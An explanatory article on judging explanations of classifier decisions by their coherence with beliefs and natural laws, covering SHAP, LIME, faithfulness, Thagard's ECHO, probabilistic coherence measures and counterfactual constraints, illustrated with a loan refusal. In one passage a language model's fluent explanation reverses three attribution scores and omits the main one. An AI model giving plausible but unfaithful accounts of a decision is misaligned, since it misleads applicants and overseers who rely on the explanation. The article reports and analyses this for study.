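# Judging Explanations of Classifier Decisions by Their Coherence with Prior Beliefs and Natural Laws

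## What it means for an explanation to fit what people already know

In research on explainable artificial intelligence, coherence means that an explanation agrees with background knowledge, which includes general laws and whatever the person receiving the explanation already believes about the subject, true or false. The explanations are of decisions made by classifiers, which are models that assign an input, such as a loan application or an X-ray, to one of several classes, such as "will repay" and "will default". Most modern classifiers are too complicated for anyone to work out the reason for a decision from their parameters, so engineers use a separate method to explain it in terms a person can follow. People then judge the explanation, and the quickest test is whether it makes sense. For example, it makes sense to refuse a loan because the applicant owes too much, but not because the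 applicant earns too much. Researchers disagree about what this test includes, how to measure it and how much it matters.

### One loan, five kinds of explanation

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a classifier from a public set of 32,581 consumer loan applications. It estimates the probability of default for each application and predicts default when that probability is above 36.2%. One applicant is 34, earns $92,000 a year, rents, has no earlier default on file, and wants to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The classifier puts the probability of default at 94%. A lender that follows the prediction would refuse the loan, and the applicant would want to know why.

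A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its influence on the output. The dominant methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP reveals the applicant's details one at a time, in many different orders, and averages how much the output changes when each detail is revealed. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, runs the classifier on them, fits a simple linear formula to the results and uses its coefficients as the scores. Pratama and Tseng combined the two methods. The loan amount had by far the largest score, +0.3297, where a plus sign means higher predicted risk. The venture purpose, the income and the age all had small negative scores.

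A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the decision, such as "if you had asked for $40,000, you would have got the loan". A rule gives a condition under which the classifier always returns the same class, such as "if the loan exceeds 80% of income and the applicant rents, predict default". (Both examples are invented.) A heatmap colours the regions of an image by their influence on the decision. It is a feature attribution whose features are pixels, so it suits the X-ray better than the loan form.

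Most applicants would choose an explanation in free text. Pratama and Tseng gave the leading scores and the applicant's profile to phi-2, a small language model, and asked for two or three sentences. Its fluent response attributed the high risk to "their age, income, and home ownership status", with the venture purpose as a further reason.

| Feature | Attribution score | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
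| Loan amount, $92,000 | +0.3297 | absent |
| Renting | positive | raises the risk |
| Venture purpose | −0.0720 | raises the risk |
| Income, $92,000 | −0.0569 | raises the risk |
| Age, 34 | −0.0092 | raises the risk |

The text reverses three scores and omits the most important one. Pratama and Tseng blame the language model's prior knowledge of credit, namely that venture lending is speculative, young borrowers are risky, and a high income is good. This explanation fits the venture purpose and perhaps the age, but not the income, where the common belief and the score agree and the text contradicts both. This is also a single case under a single prompt, and Pratama and Tseng do not estimate how often such reversals happen.

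### Three comparisons

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches how the classifier makes its decisions, and coherent to the extent that it matches somebody's beliefs. Accuracy is how well the classifier's decisions match the world, and it does not depend on the explanation.

The generated text's account of the venture purpose is coherent, since most people think of venture loans as risky, but unfaithful, since the purpose lowered this applicant's predicted risk. The attribution score is faithful but not coherent, assuming SHAP and LIME measured the influence correctly. Neither result bears on the classifier's accuracy, which would be the same with no explanation attached. On 6,517 test applications, the classifier missed 364 defaults and wrongly flagged 40 good borrowers, so it was right about 94% of the time.

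In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) adopted two terms from earlier work. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They called it dangerous to conflate the two. Their example is a text generator trained on explanations people have written. It will produce similar text, but nothing in its training ties that text to the decision it accompanies. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case when explanations have legal consequences, as in credit decisions. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) makes the same criticism of large language models' explanations of their own answers, which most evaluations had judged mainly on plausibility.

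People conflate coherence with faithfulness partly because anyone can read an explanation and judge whether it sounds right, while nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how the results of these tests vary across tasks and models, so validating faithfulness remains an open problem. The definition of faithfulness also leaves evaluators to choose what to compare with what. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines this choice for a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for selecting the reasons in credit refusal notices. It looks for grounds for the choice in the form of the explanation, the disclosure rules and the purposes of disclosure.

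Looking at an explanation is not enough to tell whether the classifier and the explanation method are both working. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of automatic measures of explanation quality, describes the possibilities for a heatmap. If it highlights something odd, the classifier may be relying on the wrong region, or the explanation method may have misrepresented a sound classifier. The classifier and the method may both be working when the heatmap highlights just what a person would look at, but they may also both have failed.

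### Two readings of one score

The −0.0720 for the venture purpose can mean that this entry on the form lowered the model's estimate of this applicant's risk. It can also mean that people who borrow for ventures are more likely to repay. The calculation supports only the first interpretation. But hardly anyone has prior beliefs about the bank's classifier, so people who check the score against what they know about business loans are checking the second. They may therefore find a score absurd even when it describes the model exactly.

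Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed that the choice between these interests affects the arithmetic. SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory:

φᵢ = the average, over all orders of revealing the features, of v(S with i) − v(S)

Here S is the set of features already revealed when feature i arrives, and v(S) is the output to expect from the classifier given only S. The difficulty lies in what to assume about the features still hidden. The interventional version fills them in without regard to the revealed ones. The observational version fills them in with values that usually accompany the revealed ones. For a linear model the interventional score is simply

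φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ),

the model's coefficient for the feature times the distance of this person's value from the average. A feature the model ignores has a coefficient of zero and scores zero. The observational version lacks this guarantee. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and left out body mass index. Body mass index still received observational credit, because it correlates with the features the model did use.

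They then tried both versions on two tasks. For loan applicants, they set the highest-ranked features to their average values one by one and tracked the predicted odds of default. Following the interventional ranking lowered the odds much faster, so a refused applicant needs that ranking. For the other task, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40, and a biologist looking for the mechanism would prefer it.

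That result does not justify concluding that X lowers risk in general, because observational scores follow correlations, and a correlate need not be a cause. Pratama and Tseng found the opposite problem, where a relevant feature gets a low score. In their classifier, a past default ranks sixteenth of seventeen features because the loan grade, an internal rating from A to G, already reflects it. A refusal letter based on these scores would leave out past defaults, so it would describe the model accurately but be misleading about the decision.

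The linear formula also explains how a SHAP score can appear to conflict with a prior belief when it does not. Pratama and Tseng explained 100 applications with SHAP and found that the score for income had its more common sign just 53% of the time. They count this as instability, and some of it may be. But if a higher income always lowers the predicted risk, applicants with below-average incomes get a positive score for income and those with above-average incomes get a negative one, so the signs split roughly in half. In that case, "Your income raised your risk" is compatible with the belief that a high income is good, because it means that this applicant's income is below average.

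### Coherence as a requirement

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), a checklist for describing and comparing explanation methods, lists coherence as usability requirement U7. An explanation should be consistent with the user's mental model, meaning their background knowledge and beliefs about the domain. Sokol and Flach add that this is achievable only if the system contains a representation of that mental model, "as otherwise there is nothing to be coherent with". For example, a lender's software would need a record that an applicant believes that venture loans are risky and that a good income counts in their favour.

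According to U7, people also mostly do not care about the reasoning behind a prediction they expected, unless its logic is broken or it contradicts general knowledge. If the prediction surprises them, as when someone who expected a loan is refused, they compare the explanation with their mental model, and the system should find the gap and fill it. Users also accept an explanation more readily when its arguments match their beliefs, but this does not show that the explanation is right.

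Sokol and Flach call the property "highly subjective", but hold that an explanation should still satisfy "a basic coherence with the universal laws", such as the ordering of numbers. This separates basic coherence from subjective plausibility. Basic coherence is agreement with logic, arithmetic, valid data values and natural laws, which hold for everyone. Subjective plausibility is how reasonable an explanation seems to a particular person, given their beliefs. Advice to borrow less than $30,000 and more than $40,000 fails for every applicant because no amount meets both conditions, while the claim that venture loans are safe fails only for people who believe otherwise.

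U7 does not require the user's beliefs to be true. The next item on the checklist, U8, calls for explanations to offer something novel, and there Sokol and Flach want consistency with the user's mental model preserved "as long as it is correct". The difference matters to an applicant who wrongly believes that lenders ignore the size of a loan relative to income. Under U7 alone, the large score for the loan amount counts against the explanation, but under U8 it is what the applicant should hear. The condition in U8 is better, though it makes the requirement harder to meet because the system must identify which of the user's beliefs are mistaken.

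In their sample sheet for LIME, Sokol and Flach wrote only that coherence "is not modelled" under U7. LIME doesn't model coherence because it uses only the classifier and a sample of altered inputs, with no information about the reader. Its scores may still agree with the reader's beliefs, for instance because the classifier has learned the same regularities that people have, but the method isn't designed to produce that agreement.

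Sokol later shortened U7 to "Comply with the natural laws (mental model)" in *Taxonomy of Explainable ML*, a set of slides from his 2023 course *Machine Learning Explainability*. The new wording doesn't strictly cover the ordering of numbers, which belongs to arithmetic rather than nature, and it merges two parts that the checklist kept separate. The slides still treat coherence as subjective, using coherence with the user's mental model as their example of a property with no unique answer.

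### Other definitions, other names

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) group the evaluation of explanations under twelve properties, one of which is coherence. They define it as consistency with "relevant background knowledge, beliefs and general consensus", and treat reasonableness, plausibility and agreement with human rationales as other names for it. This is external coherence, which is separate from internal coherence (whether the parts of an explanation fit one another) and from correctness, their word for faithfulness.

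Sokol and Flach's approach requires a model of the individual user. Nauta and colleagues instead refer to "general consensus", which can be written down in advance so that a computer can score explanations against it. That convenience may help explain the evaluation habits they found. Of 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, 73 measured exactly one of the twelve properties, often coherence. Across the papers, researchers measured coherence more often than correctness. A third of the papers offered only illustrative examples, which amounts to an informal appeal to coherence.

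Dembinsky and colleagues include "plausibility" among their seven criteria, meaning that explanations should align with human expectations. They match it to what Nauta and colleagues call coherence, but plausibility is wider. It covers expectations about the result, such as that the model attends to what a person would, and about the method, such as that different inputs should get different explanations. Nauta and colleagues place expectations about the method partly under another property, contrastivity. A method could therefore earn credit for plausibility through behaviour that has no bearing on coherence as Nauta and colleagues define it.

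*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) gives the same word another meaning, the fit between an explanation and the user's understanding of the model's inner workings.

| Source | Explanation against beliefs | Explanation against model |
|---|---|---|
| Sokol and Flach | coherence, with the user's mental model of the domain | soundness |
| Jacovi and Goldberg | plausibility, as convincingness | faithfulness |
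| Nauta and colleagues | coherence, with beliefs and general consensus | correctness |
| Dembinsky and colleagues | plausibility, as fit with human expectations | fidelity (also covers completeness) |
| *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* | plausibility, as fit with the user's idea of the model | faithfulness |

The last row can reverse the judgment of whether an explanation fits. Suppose the applicant is sure that renters repay as reliably as owners, and equally sure that the bank's software gives renters lower scores. An explanation that cites renting as the reason for the refusal fits the applicant's belief about the software, but contradicts their belief about renters if it is read as a claim about who repays.

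## How philosophers and psychologists define coherence

Philosophers treat coherence as a relation between propositions, which are claims that can be true or false. A loan applicant's belief that renters repay reliably is a proposition, and so is the counterfactual explanation "if you had asked for $40,000, you would have got the loan". A heatmap or a list of scores is not a proposition, so someone has to put it into sentences before anyone can judge whether it agrees with their beliefs. That judgment can depend on the sentences chosen.

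### From scores to claims

Age had a score of −0.0092 in the explanation of the $92,000 loan. We can describe this score by its sign, as "being 34 lowered the applicant's predicted risk", or by its size, as "age hardly mattered". Both descriptions are fair, but someone who believes that age has nothing to do with repayment will object to the first and accept the second.

An explanation can also become more coherent just by leaving things out. "The classifier predicted default mainly because of the size of the loan" agrees with what nearly everyone believes about lending. A full translation has a sentence for each of the seventeen features, including one that the venture purpose lowered the risk, which many readers will find wrong.

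Heatmaps are even more ambiguous. Suppose one highlights part of the left lung on a chest X-ray and a metal marker in the corner of the film. The heatmap is compatible with three different claims. The first, "the classifier relied on the left lung", fits what a radiologist knows about pneumonia, but the second, "the classifier relied on the left lung and the marker", does not. The third, "the left lung is diseased", is about the patient, and the radiologist would check it against the X-ray itself.

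### Thagard's seven principles

Once the explanation consists of claims, a theory of coherence has to determine which of them fit together. *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997) sets out a theory for cases where people must choose between rival explanations. The theory has seven principles, illustrated here with invented examples from the loan case.

| Principle | Content | Illustration |
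|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Coherence and incoherence run both ways | If "the loan was too large" fits the refusal, the refusal fits it |
| Explanation | A hypothesis coheres with what it explains and with its partners in the explanation; more partners mean weaker links | "The loan was large" and "the income was modest" explain the refusal together |
| Analogy | Similar hypotheses that explain similar facts cohere | Another bank refused a large loan because of its size |
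| Data priority | Observations have some acceptability of their own | The refusal letter counts before anyone has explained it |
| Contradiction | Contradictory claims incohere | "The purpose raised the risk" and "the purpose lowered it" |
| Competition | Two hypotheses that explain the same fact incohere, unless one helps explain the other or they explain something together | Loan size and loan purpose as rival reasons |
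| Acceptability | A claim's acceptability depends on its coherence with the others, and falls if it explains only a few of many relevant observations | A reason that covers one refusal out of fifty |

Data priority ties the theory to observation. Without it, a well-constructed fairy tale would be as acceptable as a true account, which is an old objection to theories that justify beliefs by coherence alone.

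The competition principle doesn't suit feature attributions very well. Thagard's example is the extinction of the dinosaurs, where scientists treat a meteorite and a fall in sea level as rival explanations even though both could have contributed. In a classifier, features normally contribute together. Anyone translating attribution scores into Thagard's theory therefore has to enter loan size and renting as hypotheses that jointly explain the decision, or they will count as competitors. But joining hypotheses in this way weakens the links, so with seventeen of them, each link has a seventeenth of its usual strength.

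The theory also works on pairs of claims, but some conflicts arise only among three. "The loan is larger than the income", "the income is larger than the savings" and "the savings are larger than the loan" cannot all be true, though any two can. This matters for basic coherence because ordering numbers produces many such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Thagard answers that known methods can convert a three-way conflict into a set of two-way ones.

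### Two explanations of the refusal in ECHO

Thagard implemented the theory in a program called ECHO. Each proposition becomes a unit with an activation between −1 (fully rejected) and 1 (fully accepted). Claims that cohere get a positive link, and claims that incohere get a negative one. A special evidence unit, whose activation is always 1, feeds the observations. On every cycle, each unit j adds up its neighbours' activations a, multiplied by the weights w of the links:

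netⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ(t)

Its own activation then becomes

aⱼ(t+1) = aⱼ(t)(1 − θ) + netⱼ(1 − aⱼ(t)) if netⱼ is positive,

aⱼ(t+1) = aⱼ(t)(1 − θ) + netⱼ(aⱼ(t) + 1) otherwise.

The decay θ lowers a unit's activation unless something renews it. Thagard's default values are 0.04 for positive links, −0.06 for negative links and 0.05 for decay. He chose them after runs in which networks settled quickly as long as the positive links were weak relative to the negative ones.

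Suppose the applicant knows that the bank refused the $92,000 venture loan but approved a $20,000 venture loan for a colleague with the same income (the colleague's loan is an invented detail). One hypothesis, Size, is that the classifier penalises loans that are large relative to income, which would explain both observations. The other, Purpose, is that it penalises venture loans, which would explain only the refusal. Because both hypotheses explain the refusal, they compete, and a negative link joins them.

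| Unit | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.0400 | 0.0764 | 0.1097 | 0.52 |
| Colleague's approval | 0.0400 | 0.0764 | 0.1096 | 0.55 |
| Size | 0 | 0.0032 | 0.0090 | 0.51 |
| Purpose | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0044 | −0.17 |

On the third cycle, for example, Purpose receives 0.04 × 0.0764 from the refusal and −0.06 × 0.0032 from Size, a net input of about 0.0029. Purpose gains activation at first, but Size gains faster because two observations support it. Eventually the negative link between them outweighs the support Purpose gets from the refusal, so ECHO accepts Size and rejects Purpose.

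The applicant's prior beliefs can change this. Suppose they believe that venture loans often go bad, which would explain why a classifier penalises them. If this belief enters the network as data, it supports Purpose exactly as much as the colleague's approval supports Size. Both hypotheses then settle at 0.32, and ECHO favours neither. If the belief enters only as another hypothesis, with no link to the evidence unit, its support for Purpose does not last. Purpose falls to −0.28 and lowers the belief to −0.19, so the applicant should start to doubt that venture loans are risky.

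Thagard counts generalisations from observation as data, so an applicant may treat the belief as data if they have seen default statistics, but not if they merely suppose it. People seldom sort their beliefs so carefully. The distinction matters here because, according to Pratama and Tseng's scores, the venture purpose lowers this applicant's predicted risk, and a firmly held prior belief would let a false explanation tie with a true one.

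### What people prefer

Psychologists have tested whether people follow such principles. Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010), in *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, describe an experiment that Read and Marcus-Newhall published in 1993. Participants read that a woman named Cheryl felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus. Thagard's theory predicts this preference for two reasons: pregnancy explains more of the symptoms than any of the other causes does, and it doesn't have to be combined with another cause. The example doesn't show which of these two advantages participants were responding to.

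Khemlani and colleagues found a preference that the theory doesn't predict. They told participants, for instance, that one spell causes lumps and spots, that another causes lumps, spots and bumps, and that a patient has lumps. Nobody knew whether the patient had the other symptoms. Participants chose the spell with fewer possible effects on 72% of such problems and the spell with more on 7%. The preference held when the experimenters told them that both spells were equally common. Thagard's principles don't penalise a hypothesis for effects that nobody has looked for. If anything, an extra effect would give the broader spell one more positive link in ECHO.

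Another team of psychologists studied everyday explanations, using 24 answers about history, public health, law and social policy from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. Each of 235 people read one answer, judged whether it was a good explanation, and then rated it on twenty other attributes. These included internal coherence (how well the explanation's parts fit together) and external coherence (how well the explanation fits with what the reader already knows).

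Internal coherence had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived quality, and external coherence 0.47. When the researchers put both into one model, the figure for internal coherence was still 0.73, but the one for external coherence fell to 0.21, too small to distinguish from zero with 24 explanations. They suggest that readers may not consider alternatives to the explanation they are given. It is also possible that few readers had firm beliefs about these topics for the answers to contradict. A doctor reading an explanation of an X-ray would usually have such beliefs, so I am not confident that background knowledge matters as little there.

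The same ratings are evidence against a preference for simplicity. Readers tended to rate answers as better when they found them more complex (a correlation of 0.49) and when the answers gave more separate root causes (0.64). Thagard's principle that a hypothesis is weaker when it needs other hypotheses to help explain something may fit scientists choosing between theories better than people judging answers on a forum.

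### Consistency from one explanation to the next

An explanation can be internally consistent and agree with everything its reader believes, yet conflict with an explanation the same system gave someone earlier. Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) study this kind of conflict in *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI*. People expect each other to be consistent over time. For example, someone who says they prefer sausages to poultry should later choose the sausages.

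Dix and colleagues define the conflict exactly by reading an explanation as a rule that applies to other inputs. If e_X is the explanation for input X, then e_X[Y] is what it implies for input Y. Suppose a bank tells one applicant that it refused the loan because they rent and asked for more than 80% of their income. If it then approves another renter who asked for 90%, the new decision contradicts e_X[Y]. If it refuses the second renter but cites the loan grade, the decisions agree but the reasons differ. If the bank retrains the classifier, the first applicant could also reapply with the same form and get a different decision, or the same decision for a different reason.

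Some of these conflicts are only apparent. LIME's linear formula describes the classifier near one application, so it may be accurate there and still fail for a distant one. Dix and colleagues suggest that the system could point out the conflict, or explain it with a training example that lies between the two cases. It could also generate artificial training examples to make the classifier consistent with its earlier explanation.

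Their strongest remedy stores each explanation as a rule, together with the neighbourhood in which it applies. When a new application falls inside a stored neighbourhood, the system applies the rule instead of consulting the classifier. This guarantees consistency as long as neighbourhoods with conflicting rules do not overlap, but it does so by changing decisions to fit the explanations. If an early explanation described the classifier poorly, its rule still decides later applications in that neighbourhood.

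### Coherence as probability

A different tradition defines coherence by probabilities, here meaning a person's degrees of belief. The philosopher C. I. Lewis proposed in 1946 that a set of claims is coherent when the rest of the set makes each claim more probable. Later philosophers wanted a number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Shogenji introduced this one in 1999:

C(A, B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

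The denominator is the probability that both claims would be true if neither made the other more or less likely. A score of 1 therefore means the claims are independent, a higher score means each supports the other, and a lower score means each counts against the other.

Let A be the claim "renting raised this applicant's predicted risk" and B the belief "renters repay less reliably than owners". Two users both give A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.6. The first thinks that the classifier learned from repayment records, so that if B is true, A probably is too. The second thinks that the bank adjusts its software in favour of groups with poor records, so that B makes A less likely.

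| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| P(A and B) | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| P(A) × P(B) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Shogenji's measure | 1.5 | about 0.67 |
| P(A given B) | 0.75 | about 0.33 |
| Overlap, P(A and B) / P(A or B) | about 0.69 | about 0.22 |

The users assign the same probability to each claim and disagree only about how the claims are connected. That disagreement alone puts one user's coherence score above 1 and the other's below 1.

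The last row gives a rival measure, overlap, which Glass and Olsson proposed independently. It is the probability that both claims are true divided by the probability that at least one is. The two measures differ when claims agree completely. If two sources make the same claim, Shogenji's measure is 10 when the claim's probability is 0.1 and 2 when it is 0.5, while the overlap is 1 in both cases. Olsson suggests that overlap measures how far claims agree, while Shogenji's measure captures how striking the agreement is.

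Shogenji's measure also rises with repetition. A claim with a probability of 0.5 scores 2 when two sources assert it and 4 when three do. That makes sense for witnesses, but an explanation that makes the same point three times would get the same increase if each sentence counted separately. Philosophers have proposed many other measures, including averages of the support among all subsets of the claims, but have not agreed on one. Computer scientists mostly use other kinds of measures for classifier explanations.

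All the probabilistic measures need probabilities that people rarely have. Thagard estimated that turning his largest ECHO network, on the dispute between Copernicus and Ptolemy, into a standard probabilistic network would require 45,348 conditional probabilities for its 143 propositions. ECHO's links supplied only 469 of them. ECHO instead uses a list of what explains what, but its weights don't directly represent degrees of belief.

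### Two impossibility results

Philosophers call a measure of coherence truth conducive if a higher score always means a higher probability that all the claims are true, given that the sources have reported them. A higher score may not mean this if the sources copied each other, or if the more coherent claims came from less reliable sources. Philosophers therefore debate truth conduciveness under favourable conditions: each report makes its claim more probable, the sources are independent (each responds only to the fact it reports on), and the sets of claims being compared come from equally reliable sources.

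Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, show that this is not enough. Let x be the chance that a source reports a claim when it is false, divided by the chance that it does so when the claim is true. Reliability is then r = 1 − x. For three claims,

P(all true, given the reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³),

where aᵢ is the prior probability that exactly i of the claims are false. They compare two sets of three claims:

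| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | All true, r = 0.9 | All true, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second set | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The second set is more probable than the first when the sources are good, but less probable when they are mediocre. Coherence depends only on the claims, so a measure of it has to rank the sets the same way in both columns. Whichever set it ranks higher will be less likely to be true than the other at some level of source reliability. The prior probability that all three claims are true is 0.05 in both sets, so a difference in this prior cannot explain the reversal.

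Bovens and Hartmann describe four assumptions as jointly inconsistent: that coherence applies to sets of any size, that it depends only on the probabilities of the claims, that any two sets can be ranked, and that more coherence means more justified belief when all else is equal. They would give up the third. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, they develop a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of sets unranked.

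The conflict doesn't arise for a single claim judged against background beliefs, as when a user checks one sentence of an explanation. Bovens and Hartmann define the coherence of such a claim as c, its probability given those beliefs. Its probability after the report is 1 / ((1 − r)/c + r), which always rises with c. With r at 0.5, the report raises a claim's probability from 0.2 to 0.33, or from 0.5 to 0.67. But the link between coherence and probability is nearly true by definition, since c already measures how probable the person thinks the claim is. If the person's background beliefs are false, a high c doesn't indicate that the claim is true.

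Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, proves a separate result for the simplest kind of agreement, where two independent sources assert the same claim. Each source is either fully reliable, with probability r, or useless, in which case it asserts the claim with a chance equal to the claim's prior probability h, whether or not the claim is true. After both reports, the probability of the claim is

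(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h)).

As h rises from 0 to 1, this probability first falls and then rises, with its lowest point at h = r/(1 + r). The turning point moves with r, so the order of two claims can flip:

| Prior probability h | Shogenji's measure | After both reports, r = 0.1 | After both reports, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.45 | 0.989 |

If the sources are probably useless, their agreement adds little, and the claim that was more likely at the start remains more likely. If they are probably reliable, their agreement on something improbable is hard to explain by chance. Olsson proves that every measure whose score varies with h in this situation goes wrong for some choice of r. The overlap measure avoids this only because its score here is always 1, so it can't be used to distinguish the two claims.

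Bovens and Hartmann's result holds fixed both the reliability of the sources and the prior probability of the whole set, while Olsson's holds fixed only the reliability. Olsson also objects that Bovens and Hartmann's example rules out less than they claim, because a measure could avoid ranking the two sets of three wrongly by giving them the same score. This is right if truth conduciveness concerns only differences in coherence. But under Bovens and Hartmann's own definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports it, a set that is at least as coherent as another must be at least as probable. Two sets with the same score would then have to be equally probable, so giving these two the same score would also violate the definition.

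### The coherentists' replies

Some defenders of coherence accept the theorems but argue that they leave room for a weaker connection. The theorems show that higher coherence does not guarantee higher probability, which a single counterexample is enough to establish. Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost all established measures, higher coherence usually came with higher probability. Olsson and Schubert showed that in a standard witness case, a higher score on some measures makes the sources more likely to be reliable, although Schubert later proved that no measure does so in general.

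Others reject the premises. Huemer disputes the standard definition of independence, and several philosophers want to hold more factors equal when comparing sets. Adding conditions makes it easier for a measure to qualify as truth conducive, but with enough of them coherence becomes truth conducive by definition. Rejecting the standard definition of independence is also a problem, because probability theory relies on it far beyond this debate.

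Philosophers also disagree about whether coherence can create support where there was none. BonJour held in 1985 that agreement among independent witnesses is convincing even if no single report has any credibility. Under the standard definitions, this is false. If a report leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, the source is just as likely to make it when the claim is false as when it is true. The likelihoods of independent reports multiply, so any number of such reports still favours neither side. Coherence can amplify the credibility of sources only if they already have some.

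It is less clear whether Thagard's theory is subject to the same limits, because it doesn't use probabilities. Poston argues that the case against BonJour depends on the probabilistic framework and doesn't carry over to Thagard's theory. Olsson expects his own theorem to carry over, because he thinks the content of a set of claims is too little to establish how likely they are to be true, however one describes the links between them. ECHO's data priority principle is at least a partial concession to that view, because it gives observations some credibility before coherence is considered.

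## Basic coherence: agreement with logic, number and natural law

A program can check basic coherence without knowing what any reader believes. Sokol and Flach name only the ordering of numbers as a universal law, but other constraints are nearly as firm. They fall into four grades, from rules without exceptions to rules that specialists only expect to hold.

| Grade | Example of a violation | Test |
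|---|---|---|
| Logic and arithmetic | A rule for applicants under 18 and over 65 | Do any values meet all the conditions? |
| Valid data | Half a credit card | Could the records contain these values? |
| Physical and causal law | An applicant who grows younger | Can a person get from the old values to the new ones? |
| Domain regularity | A higher income that raises the predicted risk | Does the output move in the expected direction when one value changes? |

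A program rejects the impossible age rule because the largest lower limit on age, 65, is above the smallest upper limit, 18. Checking comparisons between features requires a constraint solver, which either finds values that meet every condition or proves that there are none. It can also detect three-way conflicts, such as the one between loan, income and savings.

*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) calls a counterfactual coherent as long as it translates back into an entry that the original records could contain. Its main example is a set of home-loan records from FICO, a US credit-scoring company. The field for months since the last missed payment contains either a number or a code, such as −7 for people to whom the question does not apply and −9 for people with no credit record. The difference between two codes is not a number of months, so statisticians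 split the field into one column for the number and a yes/no column for each code. A search that treats these columns as ordinary numbers can half-select a code or select two at once. An earlier method made this kind of mistake with race in law school records and returned a skin colour of −0.7.

Russell adds one more yes/no column to each field, d_c, which marks an ordinary number, and requires

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ + d_c = 1, with every d either 0 or 1.

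The earlier method handled race by running once for each valid value. On the FICO records this would take about four million runs, so Russell gives the constraints to a solver that handles all the combinations in one search.

A counterfactual can pass this test and still be impossible. Russell's method generated one for an applicant who had missed a payment three months earlier, stating that the decision would have been good if that field had contained −7 and the last credit inquiry had been 14 months ago. The code −7 is a valid entry, but the applicant cannot erase a missed payment. To detect this, a program has to compare the new values with the old ones. Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, require that the new age be at least the old age, and that age rise if education rises. Their test is weaker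 than the law behind it, since it would accept a counterfactual in which a school leaver has a doctorate a year later.

Only the test for domain regularities has to use the classifier. The usual regularity is monotonicity, which *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) describes as a common requirement in practical applications. A classifier is monotonic in a feature if raising that feature's value, with everything else constant, never moves the output in the wrong direction.

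### One counterfactual, four tests

Suppose the form for the $92,000 venture loan also records the loan as a share of income, and has three yes/no columns for housing. A careless method produces this counterfactual (the numbers are invented):

| Field | On the form | Proposed | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | $92,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Income | $92,000 | $85,000 | $92,000 |
| Loan ÷ income | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
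| Rents, owns, has a mortgage | 1, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Age | 34 | 31 | 34 |

The proposal gets its arithmetic wrong, since 40,000 ÷ 85,000 is 0.47. Its housing columns correctly add up to 1, but the data are still invalid because the value for renting is 0.4, and it must be either 0 or 1. The proposal also violates physical law, by a margin of three years.

That leaves the lower income, which should not help anyone get a loan. Once the other errors are repaired, a program can run the classifier on this applicant at both $85,000 and $92,000. If the classifier approves both, the drop in income was unnecessary and the method should not have included it. If it approves only the lower income, the classifier itself breaks the regularity, and the explanation reflects this correctly. If it approves only the higher income, the repaired advice is sound. If it refuses both, the repaired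 changes no longer lead to approval, and the method has to search again. Because the repairs can fail in this way, putting the constraints into the search is safer than correcting its results.

### Forbidding changes and penalising them

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, forbid impossible changes outright. Their method solves

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x),

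where x is the application, a is a change to it, and A(x) is the set of changes open to this person. The set excludes going from five credit cards to half a card, or from having a PhD to not having one. In their experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second either to find the cheapest change or to prove that none exists.

A proof that a person has no route to approval can be as informative as a counterfactual. On records of 30,000 credit card customers, some classifiers left certain people with no such route. Ustun and colleagues traced this to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted, and suggested replacing it with one for recent defaults. A method without constraints might have recommended that these people undo their default, and nobody would have noticed that the classifier could never approve them.

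Their experiment fixed age but let education rise, so it would have allowed an applicant to gain a degree in no time. Mahajan and colleagues raise this objection, and their own method penalises violations instead of forbidding them. For age the penalty is

−min(0, new age − old age),

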